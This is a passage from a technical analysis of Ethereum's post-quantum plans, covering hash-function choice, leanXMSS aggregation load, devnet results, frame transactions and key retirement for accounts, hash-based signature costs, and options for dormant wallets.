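Ethereum had 898,286 active validators on 15 August, according to Ivezic, which works out at about 28,000 attestations per slot. A leanXMSS signature takes about 160 hashes to check, which fits the configuration on the test networks: 122 to finish the chains, 32 to climb the tree and a few more to process the vote and join the chains. The load is therefore

28,000 × 160 ≈ 4.5 million hashes per slot,

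or about 374,000 per second over 12 seconds. leanVM's reported rate of more than 500,000 Keccak operations per second is a third higher.

That margin is small if one machine has to do everything. At 500,000 per second, 4.5 million hashes take nine seconds, which leaves three seconds for collecting the votes, distributing the proof and everything else in the slot. Setty's 287,000 per second on a fast laptop would be too slow. Setty says all three functions he tested are fast enough, but he compares them with Buterin's 2024 estimate that 200,000 hashes per second would be enough for a post-quantum Ethereum, and the votes alone need nearly twice that.

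The planned subnets, however, would split the work. With 64 subnets, each would handle about 440 votes per slot, or some 70,000 hashes. A machine running at leanVM's reported rate could prove those in about 0.14 seconds, so raw hashing speed would hardly matter.

This calculation omits the work of merging the proofs. Merging requires checking earlier proofs, which is largely hashing, so a slower hash adds time to every round. Some hashes also need more than one Keccak operation. Joining the ends of 46 chains, at 32 bytes each, takes 11 operations. Account signatures and blobs would also add to the load. If an account signature took ten times as many hashes as a validator's, 300 account signatures in a block would add 480,000 hashes, or about 11%.

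Benchmarks of complete signatures avoid some of these gaps. In May, before the change of plan, leanEthereum's *leanVM* page reported 1,319 signatures per second on an M4 Max, or about 211,000 Poseidon hashes per second. At that rate, one laptop would have needed 21 seconds to process a slot's votes. An equivalent Keccak benchmark that included merging would be much better evidence than the count of raw operations.

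### What the other candidates had to offer

SHA2-256 looks like the strongest of the rejected candidates. It has had seven more years of public scrutiny than Keccak, runs faster both in ordinary execution and inside a proof, and is already part of Ethereum. The researchers pointed out that choosing Keccak saves clients from adding a third general-purpose hash, but choosing SHA2-256 would have done the same. The case for Keccak therefore rests on its wider security margin and its convenience for accounts. Smart contracts can compute Keccak-256 with a cheap built-in instruction, and *SPHINCS minus* uses Keccak-256 to lower the cost of checking hash-based signatures in a contract. Wallets could benefit from these cheaper checks even before a hard fork.

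BLAKE3 is attractive because it is fast. A faster hash function could let cheaper machines combine validators' signatures, so more people could volunteer to do it. Project Eleven's *The Quantum Threat to Blockchains* describes a proposal to use BLAKE3 in two of the US government's post-quantum signature standards, also to make them faster. Two of its four authors, Jean-Philippe Aumasson and Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn, helped design BLAKE3. Aumasson has argued that many established hash functions have more rounds than known attacks justify, which is why BLAKE3 has only seven. The Foundation's researchers rejected BLAKE3 because of its reduced number of rounds and because cryptanalysts have studied it little. They seem right to want the spare rounds if AI is likely to improve the known attacks.

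BLAKE2 is a compromise, with more rounds than BLAKE3 and eight more years of public scrutiny. Judging by the number of rounds, proving its 10-round version should be about 70% as fast as proving BLAKE3, and still much faster than proving Keccak. But clients would need to support it throughout the protocol as a third hash.

Poseidon's supporters can say that the Foundation stopped paying for attacks before anyone had found a serious one. The move to provers that work in bits did not rule out the whole Poseidon family, since *Poseidon(2)b* (Grassi, Khovratovich and colleagues, 2025) had already presented versions designed for that arithmetic. Some of the criticism was also weak. *Poseidon hash for Ethereum is NOT secure!*, a thread on Ethereum's research forum, began with a complaint that one configuration offered 127.5 bits of security, half a bit short of the usual 128. Another participant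 replied that designers could choose a larger configuration.

Some evidence from AI even favors Poseidon. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had recovered working keys for a small test version of HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. Ivezic notes that Anthropic also had the model attack Poseidon, where it improved on known attacks by a factor of less than ten, much as it did for the conventional hash SHA-1. This was only one attempt with one model, and Anthropic has not published a paper on the Poseidon result, but it is evidence against assuming that AI will easily break algebraic hashes. The better argument for dropping Poseidon is that nobody could say how large its security margin was, and faster provers meant Ethereum no longer had to accept that uncertainty.

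### The risk of relying on one function

If the whole system depends on Keccak-256, one discovery could break it. The Foundation's published answer is that it wants a security margin so wide that "breaking the hash would require completely new cryptanalysis". That is reassuring about known attacks, but the Foundation fears that AI will produce completely new cryptanalysis.

Using different hash functions for different jobs wouldn't help much. If validators signed with SHA2-256 while addresses and balances stayed on Keccak-256, a break in either function would still be a disaster, though a smaller one, and there would be two functions that could break instead of one.

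Using two hash functions would add real protection only if an attacker had to break both. Each vote could carry two signatures, one built on each function, with a separate proof for each set of signatures. At Setty's speeds, proving one hash of each kind takes about 6 microseconds on the 12-core laptop, compared with 3.5 for Keccak alone. The network would also have to carry both sets of signatures and proofs. It might eventually be able to handle that load, but the change would make an already difficult upgrade larger. Doubling the signatures also wouldn't protect the record of balances unless developers duplicated that too.

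In October, Buterin supported the hash-based approach but did not rule out using lattices later, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum’s Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan*. A lattice scheme could keep signatures safe if someone broke the hash-based ones, but addresses and balances would still depend on Keccak.

Developers can also prepare to replace the function if it proves weak. The Foundation could abandon Poseidon by changing a research plan, because no client had built it into the live network. Keccak-256 is still only a recommendation that client developers have yet to agree to. Once validators have registered keys made with it, replacing it would require another hard fork and new validator keys, possibly while someone was already exploiting the weakness.

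## The post-quantum test networks

According to Basis Desk, the Foundation wrote in its 23 November announcement of its new priority that testing had begun on an initial consensus-layer devnet. This was probably a network of 20 nodes and 10,000 validators. ethPandaOps, a team that runs Ethereum's test networks, hopes to launch a much larger successor, pq-devnet-2, on 8 December. But another group of developers had finalized blocks with post-quantum signatures about eleven months before the announcement.

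### Two series of devnets

That earlier work belongs to lean consensus, a project to redesign the part of Ethereum in which validators vote. Its first networks ran 3SF-mini, a small experimental protocol based on "three-slot finality", which would finalize blocks much sooner than Ethereum does today. pq-devnet-2 is closer to mainnet. It keeps today's epochs and committees, and six of its eight consensus clients already run on mainnet.

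"The first post-quantum consensus devnet" could therefore mean lean Devnet-1, which was the first to carry post-quantum signatures, or the 20-node network, which seems to have been the first to try them in something like the current protocol. Confusingly, the lean series also had its own pq-devnet-2 in early 2026. It aimed for 400 validators, according to *Ethlambda*, a post by LambdaClass, which builds the client of that name. A dash in the table means the published accounts give no answer.

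| Network | Dates | Consensus clients | Validators | What it tests | Finality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean Devnet-0 | Between July and December 2025 | Ream, Zeam, Qlean | — | Shared rules, without post-quantum signatures | Reached |
| Lean Devnet-1 | Late December 2025 to mid-January 2026 | The same three plus Lantern, Lighthouse and Grandine | One node per client | leanXMSS signatures | Reached, but often lost |
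| Lean Devnet-2 | Early 2026 | ethlambda and others | Target of 400 | Combining signatures | — |
| Lean Devnet-3 | In preparation in February 2026 | Zeam and others | — | Separate aggregators and subnets | — |
| Lean Devnet-4 | In preparation in April 2026 | Zeam and others | — | Merging proofs | — |
| 20-node devnet | By early December 2026 | Lighthouse; others — | 10,000 | Forerunner of pq-devnet-2 | — |
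| pq-devnet-2 | Target of 8 December 2026 | Lighthouse, Prysm, Nimbus, Teku, Lodestar, Grandine, ethlambda, Silver | 65,536 | A heavier load and different committee sizes | Not yet launched |

*A more secure Ethereum* mentions weekly devnets with more than ten client teams as of mid-2026, referring to the lean series. "Weekly" may describe the teams' coordination calls better than the networks. The 28th call was on 25 February and the 34th was six weeks later, on 8 April, while the networks moved through their numbered stages much more slowly. The only detailed results cover six clients.

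### How a test works

Separate teams write their clients from the same specification. The first three lean clients were in Rust, Zig and C++, so they had little code in common. Before the launch, developers give every node the same starting state, including the validators' public keys. Each slot then goes roughly as follows:

1. One validator's client builds a block, signs it and sends it to the other nodes.
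2. Those nodes check the signature, apply the block's changes and see whether they get the result the proposer did.
3. Validators sign votes on the block with their post-quantum keys and send them out.
4. On networks that test aggregation, some nodes combine the votes into a proof.
5. A later proposer puts the votes or the proof into a block, and every client counts them.

If enough votes arrive, the clients finalize the block. The clients must agree on every byte, because a single difference changes the fingerprint they all sign.

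*PQDevnet0*, the developers' account of the first lean network, lists the goals of the series. Signing and aggregation each had to take less than a second. Every client had to process blocks and votes on time, on hardware within Ethereum's recommended limits for node operators. Developers also record how many neighbors each node has, how much memory it uses and whether blocks are becoming final.

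Devnet-0 had no post-quantum signatures, so it mainly tested whether three new clients could work together. Most problems came from differences between the clients' settings for the software that spreads messages between nodes. The teams had no standard test cases yet, so they had to look for bugs by comparing complete copies of each client's state. The specification project, leanSpec, has since produced test cases, and LambdaClass runs them on every proposed change to ethlambda. This catches many disagreements before a client joins a network.

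### What happened on Devnet-1

Developers discussed starting with 1,000 or 10,000 validators on a planning call in July 2025, according to the agenda for *Post-Quantum Signature Devnet (aka PQ Devnet) #01* (2025). Devnet-1 was far smaller, with six servers that each had eight processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory and ran one client.

The new signatures worked. The *Lean Consensus Devnet-1 retrospective* (2026) reports that signing usually took 5 to 25 milliseconds and never more than about 50, while checking a signature took 5 milliseconds on average and occasionally 10. Both were well within the one-second limit, but signing was usually 10 to 50 times slower than the developers' goal of 0.5 milliseconds, and checking was on average about 17 times slower than their goal of 0.3 milliseconds.

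Slow signing hardly matters because a validator votes only once every 6.4 minutes, but slow checking could be a serious problem. Mainnet has about 28,000 votes per slot. At 5 milliseconds each, a node would need 140 seconds of processor time to check them individually, or 17.5 seconds if eight cores shared the work perfectly, which is still longer than a slot. Unless developers have made checking much faster since January, Ethereum therefore needs to combine votes to save computation as well as bandwidth.

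The network produced blocks throughout the test and finalized some, but it often lost finality within hours or days of a restart. The main cause was missing votes, after the teams introduced bugs while switching to a new library for hash-based signatures. Nodes also lost connection to one another, sent messages in formats that other clients couldn't read, and ran out of memory.

In one case, some clients recorded the chain's starting checkpoint as a string of zeros, while others used the first block's hash. Lighthouse published a vote containing the zeros, and Lantern rejected it. Better cryptography would not have prevented this, because Lantern rejected the vote for its contents, not its signature.

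The small number of nodes made each failure more serious than it would be on mainnet. Finality requires two-thirds of the votes, so a network of four or five equal clients cannot finalize after losing two. When the developers deliberately disconnected one of four clients, the other three kept finalizing. Mainnet can also recover from a long stall, because it gradually reduces the deposits of absent validators until those still voting hold two-thirds of the total. Devnet-1 had a fixed list of validators and could not do this.

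Recovery was a more worrying weakness. At first, a client that had dropped out could not rejoin unless the developers restarted the whole network. The teams began adding ways for clients to catch up, and tested them by shutting down one client for 10 to 30 minutes or starting one late. Most clients reached the latest block, but the network still lost finality because connections were unstable. The developers then made starting from a recent checkpoint a priority for Devnet-2.

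Devnet-1 is good evidence that separate teams can implement leanXMSS and finalize blocks with it, but not that the scheme can handle a large network. Most of its failures look like ordinary problems in new software, but switching signature libraries caused the worst ones, and every mainnet client will eventually have to make a similar switch.

### Adding aggregation

The next three lean networks introduced aggregation in stages. Devnet-2 had a target of 400 validators because the software could combine about 400 signatures per second at the time. By May, leanVM could combine 1,319 per second on a fast laptop. Some of that improvement may come from different hardware, but the software was clearly getting faster.

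Devnet-3 split the validators into subnets and had separate aggregators combine their signatures. The proposer would then only have to collect the aggregators' proofs, leaving more time to build the block. Devnet-4 would have the proposer merge those proofs too, making blocks smaller. Both stages resemble the design now planned for mainnet.

Progress was uneven. *Post-Quantum (PQ) Interop #28, February 25, 2026* (2026) records that Zeam was ready to test Devnet-3 with other clients but was waiting for them, and that it was still fixing problems with starting from a checkpoint. Six weeks later, *Post-Quantum (PQ) Interop #34, April 8, 2026* (2026) attributed instability on the devnets to the large number of teams joining. More clients make it easier to find ambiguities in the specification, but they also make it harder to keep a network running long enough to take measurements.

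By then Zeam was mostly ready for Devnet-4, apart from a limit on the number of attestations. Another team had added "key separation", which presumably gives each validator different keys for blocks and votes, since a validator that does both in the same slot would otherwise use a one-time key twice.

No report as detailed as Devnet-1's seems to have appeared for Devnets 2, 3 or 4. Separate benchmarks measure how quickly leanVM can combine signatures, but there are no published figures for how long aggregation took on a live network, how large the messages were, or how often blocks became final. Those figures would be the best evidence of whether the design is practical.

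The 20-node devnet, with 10,000 validators, would have had about 313 votes per slot, close to the load on one of 64 mainnet subnets under the assumptions used earlier. It could have been a useful test of a single subnet, but its developers do not seem to have published timings or a record of finality.

### The December test

pq-devnet-2 had not launched by 5 December, so it has no results yet. Two days earlier, developers were still working on compatibility between clients, measurement tools and committee settings, according to EconoTimes' *ethPandaOps Sets Dec. 8 Target for 65,536-Validator Ethereum Devnet* (2026). The launch could easily slip.

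If the network goes ahead as planned, it will have 182 nodes running an average of 360 validators each. Its 65,536 validators would equal about 7% of the 898,286 active on mainnet in August. They would cast 2,048 votes in each of an epoch's 32 slots.

The main experiment will test ways to divide those votes, starting with 16 committees of 128 validators per slot and finishing with one committee of 2,048. Each cycle lasts 40 epochs and each setting lasts eight, so a cycle has room for five settings. The table assumes that the number of committees halves from one setting to the next and that one machine combines each committee's votes. It uses the 3,112-byte signature and the proving times that Shukla and colleagues measured in June.

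| Committees per slot | Votes in each | Signatures in each | Proving time on 8 cores | Proving time on 2 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 0.4 MB | 0.5 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 8 | 256 | 0.8 MB | 0.9 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| 4 | 512 | 1.6 MB | 1.9 seconds | 5.6 seconds |
| 2 | 1,024 | 3.2 MB | 3.8 seconds | 11.3 seconds |
| 1 | 2,048 | 6.4 MB | 7.6 seconds | 22.5 seconds |

These are estimates, and the devnet may use different parameters or faster software, but they show that trouble is likely with only one committee. A weak machine would need almost two 12-second slots to combine the votes from a single slot, and an eight-core machine would have only about four seconds of the slot left for everything else. With 16 committees, even a weak machine has plenty of time.

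The total number of votes stays the same throughout, so developers can see the effect of concentrating them in fewer committees. If blocks become final with 16 committees but not with one, the single committee is probably too large. If blocks don't become final at any setting, the cause is more likely elsewhere. Running the settings in a fixed order could mislead developers, because a memory leak like those on Devnet-1 would get worse over time and could look like an effect of larger committees. Repeating the cycle in a different order would separate the two.

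A committee can also be large enough to put a realistic load on one aggregator, which makes the test more relevant to mainnet than the 7% figure suggests. If mainnet had 64 subnets, each would carry about 440 votes per slot, so a committee of 512 would be slightly more demanding, and one of 2,048 nearly five times as demanding. But the devnet would never have more than 16 groups of votes to combine, so it can't show whether a proposer could collect and merge proofs from 64 subnets in time.

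The developers also plan to compare ways of moving data. They will launch three versions of the network, several hours apart: the basic network, a variant called waggle, and waggle with "announce-and-pull" transport. Under announce-and-pull, a node announces what data it has, and its neighbors request only what they are missing. With 3,112-byte signatures, avoiding duplicate copies could save a lot of bandwidth. But announce-and-pull requires an extra exchange of messages before the data moves, and that delay may outweigh the savings when votes have only a few seconds to arrive.

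EconoTimes reports that the test will pair leanXMSS with a hash-based verifiable random function to replace the random numbers that BLS now supplies. The function lets a validator produce a random-looking number that nobody else can predict, along with evidence that it didn't choose the number freely. Two draft standards for post-quantum validator keys accompany the work, one on deriving the keys from a seed and the other on encrypting that seed for storage.

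Developers will collect measurements from all eight consensus clients this time, not only from Lighthouse. That should show whether a delay comes from the protocol or from one team's code. Every node will use Geth to process transactions, so the test can't find disagreements between Geth and other execution clients. One of those is Besu, built by the software company Consensys, which also builds Teku. According to EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients* (2026), the company will test the community's chosen solutions on devnets with both clients and use the results to judge whether its teams can deliver the changes.

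### What a devnet leaves out

Developers run every validator on a devnet, and there is no real money to steal. They can program some validators to misbehave, but only in ways they have already considered. They also run the aggregators, so even a perfect test would not show whether enough people would volunteer to run them on mainnet.

Home validators are another gap in the tests. Of the 182 nodes planned for pq-devnet-2, 127 are "supernodes", which handle all the blob data, and only 25 are small. Even a small server in a data center can have a much better connection than a house where someone is streaming a film. The network is also small. If each node passes a message to eight neighbors, three steps are enough to reach 182 nodes, but reaching 10,000 takes at least five. Each step adds delay, especially when messages are large.

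Even if a full-length leanXMSS key took only an hour to generate, making 65,536 of them would keep all 182 nodes busy for 15 days. The developers will therefore probably use keys valid for a much shorter period. That is sensible for testing network load, but the test would reveal little about how operators would cope with full-length keys. A 40-epoch cycle, which takes a little over four hours at mainnet speed, also wouldn't reproduce what happens over years of use, when people replace computers, restore old backups and lose track of which machine signed last.

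The devnets test validators' keys, not the separate changes that wallets will need. If they use leanXMSS from the first block, they also don't test the switch, which mainnet will have to make while running. The phased plan in *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry* requires clients to support BLS voting and post-quantum registration together for a long time. Developers rehearsed the Merge by switching live test networks from proof of work to proof of stake. A similar rehearsal would start with a BLS network, leave some validators without registered post-quantum keys, and test whether the chain kept finalizing after the switch.

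## Wallets and accounts: how users would change keys

Validator operators lose money when their software falls behind, so developers can set a deadline and expect most of them to meet it. Account owners do not face that pressure. Some open their wallets once a year, and others have died, lost their keys or forgotten that they own ether. A hard fork can give every account a new way to sign, but only the owner can create the new key and use the old one to approve the change.

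Unlike a validator, an account owner can switch to a new signature scheme without waiting for everyone else, which makes accounts easier to upgrade in this respect. The Foundation therefore plans to make new schemes available and let owners switch one at a time.

### When a public key becomes visible

Before its owner signs anything, an account reveals only its address, which is the last 20 bytes of a hash of the public key. Working backwards from the address would take about 2^160 attempts, or 2^80 with Grover's algorithm. One participant in *Tasklist for post-quantum ETH* thought even 2^80 attempts would be enough protection, because quantum computers would be much slower per step.

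The first signature permanently ends this protection, even if it isn't for a transaction. Signing a message to log in to a website reveals the public key to whoever runs the site. Most people also use the same key on rollups, so a payment on a rollup exposes their Ethereum account too.

An account that has never signed anything is safer, but only while it stays idle. When its owner sends a payment, the transaction is publicly visible for several seconds before it enters a block. Anyone able to break a key that quickly could spend the money first.

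### Drake's "bunker mode"

Because of this difference, Justin Drake urged the industry in October to move most of its assets into new wallets that had never signed a transaction, starting with the largest custodians (Wise, 2026, *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake*). He advised anyone who had to pay from such a wallet to send everything left in it to another unused one, ideally in the same block. Drake expected smaller holders to be shielded from the first wave of attacks because attackers would begin with easy targets, such as the exposed wallets of Bitcoin's founder, Satoshi Nakamoto.

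Wise points out that Bitcoin users have heard this advice since 2008, when Nakamoto recommended a new key pair for each transaction. Changing keys that often suits Bitcoin better than Ethereum, where an account often holds dozens of tokens, has loans outstanding and controls other contracts. Each token needs its own transfer, and some positions cannot be moved at all. An exchange can put its reserves in unused wallets, but the wallet it pays customers from has to sign transactions all day.

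Moving money in a hurry has its own risks, including fake wallet software and badly copied recovery phrases, and Buterin advised against rushing. Drake also conceded that moving funds out of a fresh address safely would require cryptography that blockchains don't yet have. For someone with a plain ether balance and no plans to spend it, a fresh address is still an easy temporary precaution, but the owner will eventually have to change signature schemes.

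### Frame Transactions, step by step

The protocol currently checks the signature on every ordinary account's transactions and accepts only ECDSA. *EIP-8141* (Buterin, lightclient and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting each account's own code do this check. It defines a new kind of transaction that consists of a list of calls, named frames. Some frames check that the account's owner approved the transaction, and others carry it out.

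Suppose Alice's account contains code for checking hash-based signatures, along with her new public key. She sends one ether to Bob:

1. Her wallet writes a transaction that names her address and contains two frames, one to verify and one to pay Bob. It also leaves space for a signature of a fixed length.
2. The wallet hashes the whole transaction, substituting the signature's length for its contents, and signs the hash.
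3. A node receives the transaction. The signature has the label "arbitrary", so the node makes no attempt to check it and instead runs the first frame, which calls Alice's code. The code cannot move money at this stage.
4. Alice's code reads the signature, the hash and her stored key. If they match, it executes a new instruction, APPROVE, which authorizes the remaining frames and the fee.
5. The node collects the maximum fee and runs the second frame, which pays Bob. Alice gets any unused part of the fee back.

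If the code does not approve, the transaction is invalid and cannot enter a block.

The protocol only checks whether Alice's code approved a transaction, so she can use any signature scheme that someone has written as a smart contract. If cryptographers find a weakness in it, she can sign one last transaction that installs different code and a different key. Unlike validators, she can switch without other users changing anything or developers scheduling a fork.

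Accounts without code could also use frame transactions, because the protocol would supply a default check. Wallet developers could then use one transaction format for everybody. But the default check still requires ECDSA, so it would not protect an account if ECDSA's elliptic curve were broken.

This flexibility adds risk. Today one signature check, which every client team tests, protects all ordinary accounts. If wallets use their own code instead, a mistake could expose everyone who uses that wallet. Buterin and colleagues warn that if the code approves a signature that doesn't cover the whole list of frames, an observer could reuse the approval with different payments. Their standard transaction hash covers every frame, and wallet developers would be unwise to invent their own.

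In September, the Ethereum Foundation gave Frame Transactions, a main feature of the coming Hegotá fork, an average grade of 3.89 out of 4.

### Retiring the old key

New accounts could start with post-quantum code, but existing accounts have an ECDSA master key that is hard to remove. Since the Pectra upgrade of 2025, an owner has been able to delegate an account to a wallet contract to use its features. But whoever holds the ECDSA key can still cancel the delegation or send an ordinary transaction, so adding a post-quantum check to a delegated account doesn't stop a thief who has that key.

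*EIP-8298* (Guo, Adams and colleagues, 2026) would close that route with an instruction called SETCODEFROM. The owner uses her old key one last time to delegate the account to a migration contract. The contract's code runs with the account's authority and stores her new public key and any recovery settings. It then executes SETCODEFROM, which gives the account the same permanent code as an existing wallet contract. Ethereum already rejects ECDSA transactions from accounts with permanent code, and such accounts can't be delegated again. The account keeps its address, ether and tokens.

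The code change uses at most 12,200 gas, however long the wallet code is, because the account stores only a reference to that code. The change is irreversible, and Guo and colleagues warn that an account may become unusable if it adopts the code without a working key and has no other way to set one. Good wallet software would require a test signature from the new key before retiring the old one.

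The old key would still work with many contracts that accept signed messages in place of transactions. The stablecoin DAI, for example, lets a holder sign a "permit" allowing someone else to spend her tokens. To check the permit, the contract calls ecRecover, a built-in operation that computes the signer's address from an ECDSA signature. ecRecover does not check whether the owner has retired the key, so a thief who recovered the old key could sign a permit and take her DAI. The discussion thread *EIP-8151* (2026) names DAI and Permit2, a contract that handles token permissions for the exchange Uniswap, as contracts that nobody can upgrade to fix this, because their code is immutable.

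*EIP-8151* (Guo and Consigny, 2026) would therefore change ecRecover. If the recovered address belonged to an account with permanent code, ecRecover would return an empty result, as it does for a bad signature. Old contracts would then reject the forged permit without changes to their own code.

A successful ecRecover check would use up to 6,100 gas instead of 3,000, so a contract that always allows exactly 3,000 would start rejecting valid signatures. Contracts that do the ECDSA arithmetic themselves instead of calling ecRecover would still accept retired keys.

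Rollups raise a harder problem. In the *EIP-8151* thread, a critic argued that an earlier version of the proposal would badly break existing rollups built with the OP Stack, a widely used software kit. When someone disputes a result on one of these rollups, Ethereum runs ecRecover again, possibly days later. If the signer has retired her key by then, ecRecover will return a different answer, and a correct result could be rejected. Guo and Consigny now say that such systems must apply the check to their own records or use a separate recovery method. That looks workable for rollups with active developers, but they would have to make the change before the fork.

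The Ethereum Foundation treats the two proposals as one package and expects to ship them, although their average grades were only 2.17 and 2, and they could be cut if Hegotá runs late. *Hegotá is for Hardness*, from the team behind Geth, one of the main clients, ranks both in its top tier. Without them, an owner could still abandon her old key by moving to a new address, but this is more trouble. She has to change keys or move while the curve is still secure. Afterwards, a thief could use the old key to install his own code and lock her out permanently.

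### What a hash-based signature costs

Accounts need a different scheme from leanXMSS, which is safe only if the signer never uses the same one-time key twice. Validators can use the clock to avoid reuse, but people sign at irregular times and restore one recovery phrase on several devices. SPHINCS+ avoids the problem with a huge collection of keys that can each sign a few messages. It picks a key by hashing the message with a random value, so the wallet doesn't have to record which keys it has used. If two messages use the same key, security falls only a little.

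The Foundation plans to use a version called leanSPHINCS from the J* fork. *SPHINCS minus* describes an experiment with SPHINCS-, a family of schemes whose signatures ordinary smart contracts can check today. Its headline figure, using settings from a draft US standard, is about 150,000 gas for one signature, and the measured figure was 142,000.

That figure leaves out the charge for carrying a large signature. The fourth column below estimates the total cost of sending ether to an existing account under the November draft of EIP-8141, which charges at least 64 gas per byte of signature. The last column shows the number of hashes needed to generate a key and make one signature.

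| Scheme | Signature | Gas for the check | Gas for a simple transfer | Hashes by the signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 65 bytes | 2,800 | 26,000 | — |
| SPHINCS- C13, for laptops | 3,704 bytes | 127,000 | 256,000 | 4.3 million |
| SPHINCS- C12, for hardware wallets | 6,512 bytes | 276,000 | 436,000 | 36,600 |
| Draft US standard, with SHA2-256 | 3,856 bytes | 142,000 | 266,000 | 1.07 billion |
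| The same, with Keccak-256 | 3,856 bytes | 94,000 | 266,000 | 1.07 billion |

A transfer with C13 would cost about ten times as much as one with ECDSA. The last two rows are equal because the minimum charge for data exceeds the cost of the computation in both cases. A cheaper check therefore saves nothing, and smaller signatures would help more. In a block, 300 C13 signatures would take up 1.1 megabytes, compared with about 20 kilobytes for 300 ECDSA signatures.

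Another limit in the draft, which matters more in the short run, is that nodes would pass a transaction around the public network only if checking it took no more than 100,000 gas. This keeps attackers from wasting nodes' time with slow checks that fail. Only the Keccak-256 version in the last row meets the limit, and signing with it takes a powerful laptop. Users of the other three would have to send their transactions privately to a company that builds blocks, which conflicts with the network's aim of preventing censorship. Node operators could raise the limit without a fork, at some risk to their own machines.

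Aggregation would solve much of this. Buterin and Coratger (2026), in *EIP-8288*, propose that nodes combine the signatures from many transactions into a single hash-based proof, so blocks no longer have to carry them. *SPHINCS minus* puts a leanSPHINCS check at 3,000 gas under such a system, close to ECDSA's 2,800. The paper assumed leanSPHINCS would need a hash designed for proofs because Keccak was far too slow to prove. Newer provers have weakened that assumption, and the Foundation now recommends Keccak, but nobody seems to have published a revised figure for accounts.

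Any account can install code to adopt a new signature scheme without a fork, but signatures that the code reads directly cannot be aggregated. Cheap signatures require aggregation, and adding it to the protocol takes a fork.

A simpler fix would be to build one efficient signature check into Ethereum. EIP-8355 would do that for ML-DSA, the main US lattice standard, which would appeal to institutions that must use approved algorithms. The Ethereum Foundation graded the proposal 1 out of 4 and called it "premature standardization", while the Geth team put it in its second tier. November's result against structured lattices makes the Foundation's caution look reasonable.

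### Hardware wallets, exchanges and contracts

A hardware wallet keeps the private key on a small, slow chip that never reveals it. *SPHINCS minus* reports that C12 took 47.5 seconds to sign on the chip in a Ledger Nano S+, and another version took 390 seconds. At the C12 rate, C13 would take about an hour and a half and the draft US standard about 16 days, unless the wallet stored some of the work between signatures. The researchers say a related design called JARDIN cuts signing to three seconds. Results like that will determine whether the most careful owners can use hash-based signatures.

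Wallet software also has to produce its keys differently. A typical wallet turns one recovery phrase into many accounts through a standard called BIP-32. The phrase remains safe, according to *Tasklist for post-quantum ETH*, but one mode of BIP-32, which lets a server create deposit addresses for customers without holding any private key, relies on the curve's addition rule. Hash-based keys have no addition rule, so businesses that use this mode will need another method, perhaps a small contract for each customer that forwards deposits to one main account.

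Exchanges have two further problems. Many split an ECDSA key among several machines, and like validators they would find that much harder with hash-based keys. They also sign far more often than individuals, and SPHINCS- reduces the safe number of signatures per key to between 2^14 and 2^20, depending on the version. Even an unusually active address, making about 431 transactions a year, would take 38 years to reach the smaller limit. An exchange sending 10,000 withdrawals a day would reach the larger one in 105 days, so it would have to change keys several times a year or choose a version with a higher limit.

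Multisignature wallets, which companies use to guard large sums, are contracts that release money when enough members sign. Most check the members' ECDSA signatures, so a new key on each member's account doesn't automatically protect the shared money. EIP-8151 could even lock up the money, because if three members of a 3-of-5 wallet retired their old keys, only two signatures would still count. A participant in the *EIP-8151* discussion complained that higher thresholds would make groups more likely to lose access, while lower ones would make theft easier. Some multisignature contracts can instead call a member's account code to check the signature. Members of wallets that can't do this should move the money or replace the signers before retiring their own keys.

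Staking pools depend on several kinds of key. Their validators will get new keys through the protocol, but the contracts that hold customers' ether may have administrators who sign with ECDSA, or code that checks validators' BLS signatures. The pool's developers can replace those checks if the contracts are upgradeable; otherwise, customers will have to withdraw and deposit somewhere else. The same applies to lending applications and anything else with a fixed elliptic-curve check. *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* says that migrating an account protects everything in it, but that contracts holding funds may need separate upgrades.

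Even the Frame Transactions draft includes a standard contract for businesses that pay other people's fees that still authorizes those payments with a single ECDSA key. Buterin and colleagues note that later specifications may change this.

### Owners who never move

*Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* calls dormant wallets an open governance question and cites a Foundation estimate that about 0.1% of funds are both dormant and exposed to a quantum attack. If that means 0.1% of roughly 120 million ether, it is about 120,000 ether. The DAO thief took thirty times as much, and the fork that returned the money split the network. The estimate doesn't count active owners who haven't yet moved their funds, and there would be far more of them if elliptic-curve cryptography were broken suddenly.

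The community could do nothing and leave the money to whoever breaks the keys first. This would follow Ethereum's existing rules, under which a valid signature is enough to spend. But it would reward thieves, and other holders would be hurt if large amounts of stolen ether were sold quickly.

A fork could instead freeze old accounts by refusing ECDSA transactions after a certain date. This would stop thieves, but it would also lock out an owner who came back a year later with the right key. People bought ether on the understanding that nobody could take it from them for being absent. A freeze would break that promise to blameless owners, including heirs, prisoners and people who had locked a key in a safe for twenty years. It would also set a precedent by showing governments and creditors that developers could block accounts when they thought the reason was good enough.

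Buterin proposed a way to soften a freeze in March 2024, in *How to hard-fork to save most users' funds in a quantum emergency* (2024). Most wallets don't pick a private key directly. They start from a secret x, such as a recovery phrase, and hash it to get the key. The address A is then

A = last 20 bytes of Keccak(public key of H(x)),

where H stands for the wallet's hashing steps. Someone who breaks the curve can work back from the public key to the private key H(x), but to reach x he would also have to reverse the hash. The owner knows x and the thief does not, even when both have the private key.

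Buterin's emergency fork would cancel every block after the first signs of large-scale theft and disable ordinary ECDSA transactions. An owner could then submit a STARK, a hash-based proof, to show that she knew a secret value x from which her address was derived, without revealing x. The proof would also specify new code for the account, and she would use that code from then on. Since STARKs are large, nodes could combine many into one.

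One reply objected that once attackers could break keys quickly, nobody could tell a thief from the real owner. That is true of payments already made, but the proof can still identify the owner, because it requires something a thief cannot compute. The objection is stronger against canceling blocks, which would erase honest payments along with the thefts. A thief who emptied only a few wallets a week also might not trigger the fork until it was too late to undo the damage.

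Recovery would also exclude people who have no x to prove, either because their wallet chose a private key at random or because they kept the private key but lost the phrase. Their accounts would stay frozen. Still, most absent owners could lift the freeze at any time with a proof and would lose only convenience, which answers much of the property-rights objection. Developers would have to build and test the proof system before an emergency, and agree on which wallets' hashing steps it should accept.

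## Blobs: replacing the commitments that rollups rely on

Nodes delete each blob after 4,096 epochs, about 18 days, so developers can change how new blobs work without converting old ones or worrying about absent owners. The difficulty lies in the cryptography and the rollups that depend on it.

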